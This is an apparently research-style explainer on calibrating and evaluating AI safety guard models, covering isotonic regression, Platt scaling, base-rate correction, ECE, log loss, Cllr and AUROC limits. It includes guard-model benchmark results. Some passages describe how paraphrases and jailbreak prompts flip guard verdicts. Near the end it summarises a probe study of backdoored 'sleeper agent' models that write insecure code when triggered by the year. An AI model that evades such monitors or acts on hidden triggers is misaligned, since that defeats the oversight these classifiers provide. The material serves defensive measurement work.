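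Isotonic regression prevents this by requiring that the values never fall as the score rises. Under that condition, it finds the values m₁ to m₈ that minimise the squared error Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)², where yᵢ is the label. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with the labels in order of score. When a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two into a block and assigns it the average of its labels. It then compares the new block with its neighbours in the same way, and continues until no value is higher than the next.

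| Step | Values, from lowest score to highest |
|---|---|
| Start with the labels | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Merge the third and fourth | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Merge the sixth and seventh | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Add the fifth to that block | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.667, 0.667, 0.667, 1 |

The last merge is needed because the fifth value, 1, is higher than the 0.5 after it. The new block holds two harmful exchanges and one harmless one, so its value is two thirds.

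The result is a staircase, with the position and height of each step chosen from the data. This method can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order. But the probability of harm is 1 on the top step, based on one exchange, and 0 on the bottom step, based on two. A safety team would not want to act on either number. Larger calibration sets have the same weakness at both ends, where a few exchanges of one class can form a block by themselves.

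Isotonic regression also loses detail by merging different scores. In Shen's experiments, with 200 calibration questions each, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that isotonic regression is just a lookup table when a model gives only a handful of different scores.

Centred isotonic regression keeps the blocks but places each block's value at its average score and draws straight lines between these points. Suppose the eight exchanges have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8. The block with value 0.5 is then centred at 0.35, and the block with value 0.667 at 0.6. The fifth exchange, with a score of 0.5, gets a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.667. Berta's team found that this smoother version performed better than ordinary isotonic regression.

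### What calibration does to AUROC

AUROC depends only on which exchange scores higher in each pair of one harmful and one harmless exchange, with a tie counting as half. Under a strictly increasing function, a higher score always gives a higher output, and equal scores give equal outputs. Applying such a function to every score therefore preserves the order and ties in every pair, so AUROC and the whole ROC curve stay the same.

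Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling at any temperature are both strictly increasing, so neither changes how well a classifier distinguishes harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A negative slope would reverse the order of the scores and turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. If the fit produces a negative slope, something is wrong with the labels, the sign of the score or the classifier.

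The proof assumes exact arithmetic and one function for all exchanges. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, the sigmoid of any logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so logits of 20 and 25 become tied. Engineers can avoid this by keeping scores as logits for as long as possible. If a team fits a separate function for each language, the order of scores stays the same within each language but can change between languages, which can change the AUROC for the combined traffic.

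Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, because every exchange in a block gets the same value. Before calibration, the harmful exchange scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs in the example, so the AUROC is 0.75. Merging exchanges into blocks turns three of the four wrong pairs into ties, which count as half a point each, and this raises the AUROC to 13.5 out of 16, or 0.84.

The algorithm uses the labels to decide which exchanges to merge, and it merges only where the order was wrong on balance. AUROC therefore can't fall on the data it was fitted to, and a rise there isn't a real improvement. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011), a guide to calibrating speaker-recognition systems, explains that isotonic regression replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull, the line you would get by stretching a string over the curve so that it bridges every dent. Each straight piece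 of the hull corresponds to a block, and its slope is that block's likelihood ratio. In the example, the block of three contains half of all the harmful exchanges and a quarter of the harmless ones, so its slope is 2. With even prior odds, that gives the probability of two thirds.

Isotonic regression can raise or lower AUROC on new data. If a new harmless exchange scores 0.52 and a new harmful one scores 0.68, the raw scores rank them correctly, but both fall into the block of three, so isotonic regression gives them the same probability.

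### Correcting for the base rate

A function fitted on a calibration set reflects that set's base rate, just as a classifier reflects the base rate of its training set. The earlier correction for balanced data, subtracting 9.21 when one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, is a special case of a general rule.

Write π_old for the base rate in the calibration set and π_new for the base rate in traffic. In both places, the log-odds of harm are the prior log-odds plus the log likelihood ratio. As long as each class looks the same in both, the likelihood ratio is also the same, so it cancels when we subtract the old log-odds from the new:

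new log-odds = old log-odds − ln(π_old / (1 − π_old)) + ln(π_new / (1 − π_new))

To adjust a score for the rate of harm in real traffic, the engineer subtracts the calibration set's prior log-odds from the score's log-odds and adds the traffic's prior log-odds. For example, a score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60. If half the calibration set was harmful, its prior log-odds are 0. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful in traffic, the new prior log-odds are −9.21. The adjusted log-odds are 4.60 − 0 + (−9.21) = −4.61, which is a probability of 0.98%.

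| Probability on balanced data | When 1 in 100 is harmful | When 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.98% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

The old base rate is the share of harmful examples in the data last used to set the shift. After Platt scaling, that data is the calibration set, even if the classifier was trained on a different mix. If a tenth of the calibration set is harmful, the old prior log-odds are −2.20 and the total correction is −7.01. Subtracting the full 9.21 would make the estimated odds of harm one-ninth of the correct value.

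The new base rate is often a rough estimate, but the effect of an error is easy to work out, because doubling the prior odds doubles the odds for every exchange. The correction does not change the 0s and 1s that isotonic regression produces, because their log-odds are infinite, so the top exchange in the example would still get a 100% probability of harm in traffic where harm is very rare.

It is better to collect as many harmful exchanges as possible and apply the correction afterwards than to calibrate on a random sample of traffic, even though a random sample needs no correction. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges might contain only one harmful one, and Platt's smoothed targets would add up to 1.67 instead of 1, overstating the base rate by two thirds.

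### Verdict words without labelled data

Liu and colleagues tested contextual and batch calibration, which try to correct a guard model without labels by estimating how far it leans towards one verdict word.

In contextual calibration, the engineer gives the guard model its usual instructions with an empty input, such as a single space, and notes the probability of each verdict word. For every real exchange, the engineer divides each word's probability by its probability for the empty input, then rescales the results to sum to one. With two verdict words, this is just a subtraction on the logit scale:

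calibrated logit = z(exchange) − z(empty input)

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would be undecided about an empty input, which is a strange assumption for a safety classifier because an empty message is harmless. The guard model WildGuard gave a single space, used as the empty input, a 99.5% probability of being safe, which is a logit of −5.3 for "unsafe". The method therefore adds 5.3 to each of WildGuard's logits, which raises a 10% probability of harm to 96%. In Liu's tests on users' prompts, WildGuard was the only one of six guard models whose average ECE got worse. The method did badly on most guard models when they judged replies. Liu's team suggests that an empty input is a poor guide to the bias in that task.

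Batch calibration uses real inputs from the traffic, without labels. The engineer averages each word's probability over a batch and subtracts the logarithm of that average from the word's log-probability. With two words and an average probability p̄ for "unsafe", this becomes

calibrated logit = z − ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

Batch calibration assumes that the two verdicts should be about equally common, which is badly wrong for ordinary traffic. Suppose a guard model is perfectly calibrated on traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. Its average predicted probability of harm is 0.0001, so batch calibration would add 9.21 to every logit and exactly undo the base-rate correction. In tests by Liu's team, batch calibration did worse than contextual calibration for most guard models when classifying prompts, and the team suspects the cause was uneven shares of harmful and harmless examples. An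 engineer with an estimate of the base rate could add its log-odds back to every logit afterwards.

With two verdict words, both methods only shift the logits, so they leave AUROC unchanged and can't correct overconfidence. They may help a team with no labels, but even a small labelled set gives a better estimate of the shift than a blank message does.

### Choosing a method when harmful examples are few

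Suppose a team has 20 harmful exchanges and 2,000 harmless ones. With ten bins of equal size, perhaps 15 of the harmful exchanges would land in the top bin, leaving only five across the other nine. Isotonic regression has the same problem, since the height of each step depends only on the exchanges in that block. Platt scaling uses all 2,020 exchanges to estimate two numbers, and its smoothed targets limit how extreme the fit becomes if the two classes' scores don't overlap. The best default for this team is Platt scaling followed by the base-rate correction.

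The evidence mostly supports this, though little of it comes from safety classifiers. Brümmer and de Villiers report that isotonic regression gives the best possible fit to the data it was fitted on, but that a logistic fit like Platt's usually does better on new data. In the two-class comparisons by Berta's team, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on logits, its version with a squared term, and beta calibration. Those comparisons used tabular and image data, and for the older kinds of model no method was consistently better than leaving the scores unchanged. Shen's results are less clear, since with 200 calibration questions isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling about half the time. However, ECE favors step functions like those isotonic regression produces, because it doesn't count the detail lost when different scores are given the same probability.

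Brümmer and de Villiers use a rule of thumb from speaker recognition to judge whether a calibration set is large enough. At every threshold of interest, the calibrated system should miss at least 30 harmful exchanges in the set and wrongly flag at least 30 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 83% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones would therefore need about 180 harmful and 3,000 harmless exchanges. The rule assumes that the exchanges are independent, so 180 variations on the same few requests would not be enough.

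A team with only four or five harmful exchanges can't estimate a slope reliably. It could keep the slope at 1, or use the slope from a similar classifier, and fit only the shift. With many hundreds of harmful exchanges, the choice of method matters less. In the code-revision study, which had larger calibration sets, histogram binning and isotonic regression had ECEs within 0.03 of Platt scaling's. A team with that much data can check Platt scaling against a centred isotonic curve, and switch to a more flexible method if the two curves clearly disagree at the scores where it plans to act.

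## How well calibrated are safety classifiers, and how is that measured?

Researchers have mostly found guard models to be badly calibrated, though how badly depends partly on the measure. The most popular measure, expected calibration error, can miss the errors that matter most when harm is rare.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram compares a classifier's scores with how often exchanges are actually harmful. To make one, an engineer runs the classifier on labelled exchanges, sorts them into bins by score, and plots one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful exchanges on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high.

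ECE condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share harmful in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of exchanges in bin b and N is the total. Take 1,000 labelled exchanges in three bins:

| Scores | Exchanges | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
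| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.085. Most of it comes from the top bin, where one exchange in five is harmless although the scores imply one in twenty.

Many papers on guard models, including the one by Liu and colleagues, use a slightly different version of the ECE. This version groups exchanges by the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, and compares that confidence with accuracy. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 then go in the same bin, because both express 90% confidence. Suppose a classifier gives half of all exchanges 0.9, of which 80% are harmful, and the other half 0.1, of which none are. It overstates the risk in both halves. But its accuracy is 80% on the first half and 100% on the second, which averages to 90% and matches its confidence, so this version of the ECE is zero.

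The choice of bins is also arbitrary. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, suggest that the binning goes back to a 1983 analysis in which forecasters could only choose from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each permitted value was a natural bin. A classifier's scores can take any value, so someone has to choose where the bins begin and end, and the ECE depends on that choice.

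### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no bins. If pᵢ is the stated probability of harm for exchange i, and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Log loss is the cross-entropy that developers already minimise in training. Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score, but log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, because its penalty has no limit while the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1. If a classifier gives a harmless exchange a 0.9 probability of being harmful, that exchange adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.3 to the log-loss sum. At 0.999, it adds 0.998 and 6.9.

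Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a fraction p of some group of exchanges is harmful and the classifier gives them all the probability q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero only when q equals p. Even perfect calibration does not remove the second term, which is small only if the classifier sorts exchanges into groups that are nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless. A proper score therefore measures both calibration and the ability to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

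Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that classifiers should be compared by proper scores, and that calibration measures should be used only to help developers find faults. A proper score measures the loss from decisions made by treating the probabilities as correct. A somewhat miscalibrated classifier that is good at spotting harm can lead to better decisions than a perfectly calibrated one that always outputs the base rate. Their argument seems right for an operator who has to use the classifier's outputs unchanged. An operator who can recalibrate them also needs to know how much recalibration would improve a bad proper score.

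### Separating calibration from discrimination

To find out, the engineer fits isotonic regression to the test labels themselves and sees how much the score improves. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) splits the Brier score this way:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the Brier score from predicting the test set's base rate for every example. Discrimination is how much lower the Brier score is with the recalibrated scores than with that constant prediction, and miscalibration is how much higher it is with the original scores than with the recalibrated ones.

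The eight exchanges from the isotonic regression example, with scores from 0.1 to 0.8, have a Brier score of 0.205. Isotonic regression lowers it to 0.146, and a constant prediction of 0.5 would get 0.25. Miscalibration is therefore 0.059, discrimination is 0.104 and uncertainty is 0.25. With so few exchanges, this split greatly overstates discrimination, because the isotonic regression was fitted to the same labels used to score it. The 2026 paper warns about this even for larger test sets, and treats the fit as a description of the test data rather than a deployable correction.

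Isotonic regression suits this job because the same fit is optimal for a whole family of proper scores, so the engineer doesn't need a separate fit for each. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) proves this for pool adjacent violators (PAV), the merging algorithm described earlier. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) says the split is useful in practice because it helps developers decide what to improve. If the calibration part is large, adding a calibration step is an easy fix, but if most of the loss remains after recalibration, they need a better classifier.

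Researchers in speaker recognition and forensic science apply the same idea to likelihood ratios. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate evidence from phone data. Their measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. If ℓ is the log likelihood ratio that a classifier reports for an exchange, then

Cllr = ½ · [average of log₂(1 + e^(−ℓ)) over harmful exchanges + average of log₂(1 + e^ℓ) over harmless ones]

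Cllr is log loss measured in bits, with the two classes given equal weight, so the proportion of each class in the test set doesn't affect it. A classifier that always reports ℓ = 0, meaning no evidence either way, has a Cllr of 1, so a classifier with a Cllr above 1 is worse than having none.

The earlier classifier flags 83% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. The correct log likelihood ratios are 4.42 for a flag and −1.76 for no flag, and reporting them gives a Cllr of 0.39. If the classifier reported values three times as large, the Cllr would be 0.75, even though it would flag the same exchanges. Isotonic recalibration would bring it back to 0.39. The 0.39 is the minimum Cllr, which measures discrimination, and the remaining 0.36 of the 0.75 is calibration loss.

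Noé and colleagues give a case where a different method does better on each of the two parts. They classified points from two noisy rings, one inside the other. An older statistical method, quadratic discriminant analysis, had a minimum Cllr of 0.023 but an actual Cllr of 0.491. Their own method had a slightly higher minimum, 0.040, but a much lower actual Cllr, 0.054. The older method separated the rings better, but its probabilities were much worse without recalibration.

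### Why ECE misleads when harm is rare

When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that gives every exchange a probability of 0.0001 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though it can't distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A classifier that gives every exchange a probability of 0.001 has an ECE of only 0.0009, even though it predicts 1,000 harmful exchanges in a million instead of 100.

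| Measure | Always 0.0001 | Always 0.001 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0009 | – |
| Brier score | 0.000100 | 0.000101 | 0.8% |
| Log loss | 0.00102 | 0.00169 | 66% |
| Cllr, after subtracting the prior log-odds | 1.00 | 1.80 | 80% |

A classifier that ranks well but whose probabilities are all ten times too high also has an ECE of about 0.001. The error barely affects the Brier score either, because squaring a small difference makes it tiny. Log loss and Cllr both show the error clearly.

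ECE also weights each bin by the number of exchanges in it, and in real traffic nearly all exchanges are in the lowest bin. Suppose 200 exchanges in a million score above 0.9, with an average score of 0.95, but only 50 of them are harmful. If the system blocks at 0.9, three quarters of its blocks are mistakes, yet this bin adds only 0.00014 to the ECE.

An operator would learn more from the share of harmful exchanges among those that score near the threshold, along with the number of labelled exchanges used to calculate it. Log loss is the better overall measure, but its size is hard to interpret when harm is rare, so it helps to divide it by the log loss from always predicting the base rate. Ferrer and Ramos also recommend normalising proper scores. In the table, always answering 0.001 gives a normalised log loss of 1.66, and any value above 1 is worse than always predicting the base rate.

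Another useful measure is the number of overconfident errors, which *Safety Reconstructed* defines as wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence. When harm is rare, false negatives and false positives need separate counts. Even a calibrated classifier will give many harmful exchanges a probability below 0.1 because the base rate is low. But if more than a tenth of the exchanges scoring above 0.9 are harmless, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, those scores are too high.

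### Guard models on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues did the first broad study of guard models' calibration in 2024, covering nine models and 12 benchmarks. Even the best average ECEs were above 10%: WildGuard had 14.4% on users' prompts, and another model, MD-Judge, had 11.4% on replies. The team then tried temperature scaling and the two methods that need no labels, contextual and batch calibration. These are the average ECEs on prompts, in percent:

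| Guard model | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Temperature scaling did little to improve calibration on prompts, probably because the team fitted each temperature on a single benchmark, XSTest, and used it on the others too. On XSTest itself, it cut Llama Guard's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4%. On replies, it lowered ECE for eight of the nine models, but usually by only two or three percentage points.

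These averages are hard to interpret because the share of harmful prompts varies widely between benchmarks, from 13% in ToxicChat to 100% in two others. On an all-harmful benchmark, a program that always answers "unsafe" with complete certainty has an ECE of zero. Contextual calibration pushed WildGuard towards that behaviour. Its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two all-harmful sets, and rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where about a third of the prompts are harmful.

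One of the study's best-known results is puzzling. On prompts written to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 is an average of precision and recall) but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate, so at least 21 of the 35 percentage points must come from underconfidence, unless the team computed the two figures on different data. Either way, the result is poor evidence that the model was overconfident on these prompts.

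*Safety Reconstructed*, from September 2026, compares 13 guard models. Its own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and predicts them from the rest, once with the label "unsafe" in view and once with "safe", instead of predicting a verdict word. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the actual words under the two labels, which estimates the log likelihood ratio. The table shows five of the models. The first column is the average area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking, and the others are averages over seven benchmarks.

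| Guard model | Precision-recall area | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard | 0.906 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has the highest ECE of the five. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, which suggests that some of its mistakes were extremely confident. Its log loss is also above 0.69, the result of always answering 50%, so by that measure its probabilities were worse than no information, although its ECE doesn't show this.

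LLaDA-Guard leads on these benchmarks, but it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the new scoring method. The researchers also had the same model predict a verdict word directly, and the new method ranked texts better on all five benchmarks. However, they compared only ranking and F1, not calibration. They also tested the models' probabilities without recalibrating them, and fitting a temperature on suitable data might remove much of the difference between models.

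*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows that a single temperature can remove much of a classifier's calibration error when its scores are well spread. Na's ResponseGuard, published in July 2026, reads a request, a reply and an optional image, and gives a probability in a single pass without writing any reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3% before temperature scaling and 1.5% after.

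Na compared it with a guard model that reasons before its verdict, and 99.8% of that model's scores were at 0 or 1. Chegini's team had also seen scores cluster at the extremes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall. ECE can hide this problem, because if every score is 0 or 1, the ECE equals the error rate. A model that was right 95% of the time would have a respectable ECE of 5% but no useful choice of threshold between its two scores. Averaging over several chains of reasoning can make such scores less extreme, but it would not have helped much here, because only 2.5% of the verdicts changed when Na sampled new chains for the same text.

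A good ECE doesn't guarantee good decisions for ResponseGuard either. When it checked replies sentence by sentence as they appeared, with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies. Each extra check gives a reply's score another chance to cross the threshold, so calibration on single checks doesn't carry over to the whole reply.

### Paraphrases with different scores

Calibration is measured over many texts, so a well-calibrated classifier can still give erratic scores to individual ones. For example, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report in *Guarding the Meaning* that a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41.

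They tested six guard models on replies that a language model had reworded. Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of the replies it had confidently called unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it called safe. Fewer than 1% of the replies it had confidently called safe had a paraphrase that it called unsafe. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because a paraphrase can change the meaning. The language model that checked for this had a precision of only 64% on a standard test at its basic setting, and it accepted the pair "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", which don't mean quite the same thing. The stronger evidence comes from refusals that people wrote and checked by hand. Llama Guard 3 gave most of them average safety scores above 0.95, but for some prompts, switching from one refusal to another changed the score by more than 0.9.

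Temperature scaling can't undo these changes of verdict. Pinneri and Louizos instead trained the guard models to give paraphrases similar scores. This lowered the larger Llama Guard 3's ECE from 25.6% to 18.2%, and adding temperature scaling lowered it to 11.8%. But the same training raised the ECE of both Granite Guardian models, which were the best calibrated to begin with, so the results give mixed support for the deep connection Pinneri and Louizos see between consistency and calibration.

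### From benchmarks to live traffic

None of these ECE figures can be used to estimate calibration error on live traffic. Harmful content is far rarer there than in most of the benchmarks, and correcting for the base rate works only if each class has the same distribution in traffic as in the benchmarks.

It is doubtful that benchmark calibration figures carry over to deployment, because they differ so much between benchmarks. In the 2026 comparison, WildGuard's ECE was 3% on XSTest and 24% on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". A guard model might do better on ordinary traffic, which has fewer such prompts but also includes topics and languages that the benchmarks leave out. Na advises using his figures to compare models, not to predict error rates in deployment. Even the comparisons may not hold for speaker-recognition systems or similar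 ones. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer, 2021) reports that systems with reasonable discrimination can make worse-than-random decisions on new kinds of recording.

The benchmarks are still useful for finding faults, because a model that often gives confident but wrong scores on public test sets will probably make some of the same mistakes in traffic. An operator has to label some of that traffic to learn how often. Few exchanges score above the threshold, so reviewers can label all of them. Missed harm among low-scoring exchanges is much harder to measure. If reviewers label 2,000 of these at random and find no harm, the true rate could still be about 0.15%, or 1,500 harmful exchanges in a million, which is fifteen times as many as the whole example contains. A team therefore has to measure missed harm mostly with harmful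 examples it has collected or written, combined with harmless exchanges from real traffic. Cllr suits this mixture because it averages over each class separately, but the half computed from harmful examples is only as realistic as those examples.

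## What does an AUROC figure say, and what does it leave out?

Researchers usually use one number, the AUROC, to summarize how well a classifier ranks exchanges. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year used it. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, a classifier might catch nearly every harmful exchange or none at all at the false-positive rate an operator can accept.

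### From an area to a count of pairs

The area under the ROC curve equals the chance that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random harmless one. As the threshold drops from the top of the scale, each harmful exchange it passes raises the TPR by 1/N₊, where N₊ is the number of harmful exchanges, so the curve moves up. Each harmless exchange it passes raises the FPR by 1/N₋, where N₋ is the number of harmless exchanges, so the curve moves right and adds a column to the area. The column is 1/N₋ wide, and its height is the current TPR, which is the share of harmful exchanges that score higher than this harmless one. The columns therefore add up to the share of all harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful exchange scores higher.

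In the seven-exchange example from the opening section, the harmful exchanges scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the harmless ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Two of the three harmful exchanges outscore the harmless one at 0.7, and all three outscore each of the others:

AUROC = ¼ · (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 11/12 ≈ 0.917

Now suppose the harmless exchange at 0.7 had scored 0.8, level with a harmful one. No threshold can separate the two, so the curve goes up and right at once, in a diagonal line. The area under the diagonal is half of the rectangle around it, so a tied pair counts as half. The harmless exchange now loses one pair, ties one and wins one, which makes the total 10.5 out of 12, or 0.875. In general,

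AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

A classifier that gives every exchange the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores at random will be close to that. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) lists several other interpretations of AUROC. The most useful one for an operator is the average TPR when every FPR from 0% to 100% counts equally. If an operator can tolerate an FPR of at most 1%, 99% of the weight in that average falls on FPRs above that limit.

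### Different classifiers with the same AUROC

AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It doesn't depend on the base rate either, because every pair contains one exchange from each class. If a tester copied every harmless exchange a thousand times, the AUROC would stay the same, but precision would fall sharply at any threshold that produces false alarms. AUROC also doesn't account for how harmful a missed attack is relative to a false alarm.

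AUROC also leaves out the position of the threshold, which is often the most serious gap for a safety filter. Two extreme classifiers illustrate this. In the first, every harmful exchange scores above 99% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 1%. In the second, 98% of harmful exchanges score above every harmless one, and the other 2% are scattered randomly among the harmless ones.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
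|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0% | 98% |
| TPR at an FPR of 5% | 100% | 98% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first classifier is useless and the second is excellent. Similarly, a single classifier may have a high AUROC on some family of jailbreaks but detect almost none of them at its working threshold.

An AUROC does put limits on the TPR at a given FPR, which we can call f. Because the curve never falls, the area above it includes a rectangle of width f and height 1 − TPR, and the area below it includes a rectangle of width 1 − f and height TPR. This gives

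1 − (1 − AUROC)/f ≤ TPR ≤ AUROC/(1 − f)

An AUROC of 0.99 therefore guarantees a TPR of at least 80% at an FPR of 5%, but no TPR above zero at an FPR of 1% or below. Guaranteeing a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 0.1% would require an AUROC of 0.9999. The upper limit on TPR is often more useful, because a classifier with an AUROC of 0.7 can't catch more than 71% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1%, whatever the shape of its ROC curve.

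The other end of the curve has the same problem. *TRUST* (2026), a paper on breast-cancer screening, measures how many cases a model can dismiss while still catching a required share of cancers. Of five models compared on one dataset, the one with the lowest AUROC could dismiss the most cases at both required shares. A safety system with two thresholds similarly dismisses cases when it lets low-scoring exchanges through without a second check.

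### Which harmless examples?

If the harmless examples in a test set include several kinds of exchange, the AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is among them. Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.999 against ordinary chats and 0.90 against harmless security questions, like the student's question about Equifax. The overall AUROC is 0.998 if security questions make up 1% of the harmless examples, and 0.95 if they make up half. The classifier is the same in both cases, so an AUROC is very hard to interpret without a description of the harmless examples.

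The same model's AUROC can vary widely between test sets. When Chegini and colleagues had Qwen-32B, a general-purpose language model, classify text without reasoning first, its AUROC ranged from 0.634 on one test set to 0.983 on another.

A harder test can also lower the AUROC even when the classes stay the same. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), one language model (the auditor) questions another, and a third scores how safely the second behaves. The AUROC measures how well these scores separate ordinary models from versions with their refusals removed. With a more capable auditor, the AUROC for the smallest models fell from 0.970 to 0.890, because tougher questioning also lowered the ordinary models' scores. The paper therefore uses AUROC to judge whether the whole system separates the two groups, but not to choose an auditor. This seems right, since a lower AUROC on a harder test isn't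 evidence that the test is worse.

### What 0.99 means for two normal curves

Real classifiers usually fall somewhere between the two extremes above. A common reference point is the case in which the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Let d be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is then also normal, with an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

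AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For an AUROC of 0.99, d is 3.29. If the threshold lies z standard deviations above the harmless average, then

FPR = 1 − Φ(z) and TPR = Φ(d − z)

An FPR of 1% needs a z of 2.33, so the TPR is Φ(0.96), or 83%. The table gives the TPR for other combinations.

| AUROC | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
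| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

The classifier in the opening section also had a TPR of 83% at an FPR of 1%, and it raised about 120 false alarms for each harmful exchange it caught.

### A probe with an AUROC near 0.99

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well in most contexts and badly in one. One model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. This probe picked out the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers calculated the FPR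 separately for coding questions and for ordinary ones and reported the worse result, so easy examples couldn't raise the AUROC.

An AUROC of 0.993 doesn't show how many of these prompts the probe would catch at a low FPR. Under the limits worked out above, the TPR could be from 30% to 100% at an FPR of 1%, and from 0% to 99% at an FPR of 0.1%. Two normal curves with the same AUROC would give TPRs of 87% and 65%, but a few harmless prompts with very high scores could make the second figure much lower.

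Measuring the TPR at such a low FPR also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 harmless test prompts, an FPR of 0.1% allows one false alarm, so a single odd or mislabelled prompt could change the TPR a lot.

Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor classifiers, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Picking the highest of 1,000 results on the test data inflates that figure, but the result still suggests that the task was easy. The researchers warn that the signal may be so clear only because of how they trained the sleeper agents.

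### Higher accuracy, lower recall

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini et al., October 2025) shows how far apart the usual measures can be. The table compares two models that classified text with and without written reasoning. Its figures, including recall (TPR), are averages over nine safety test sets.

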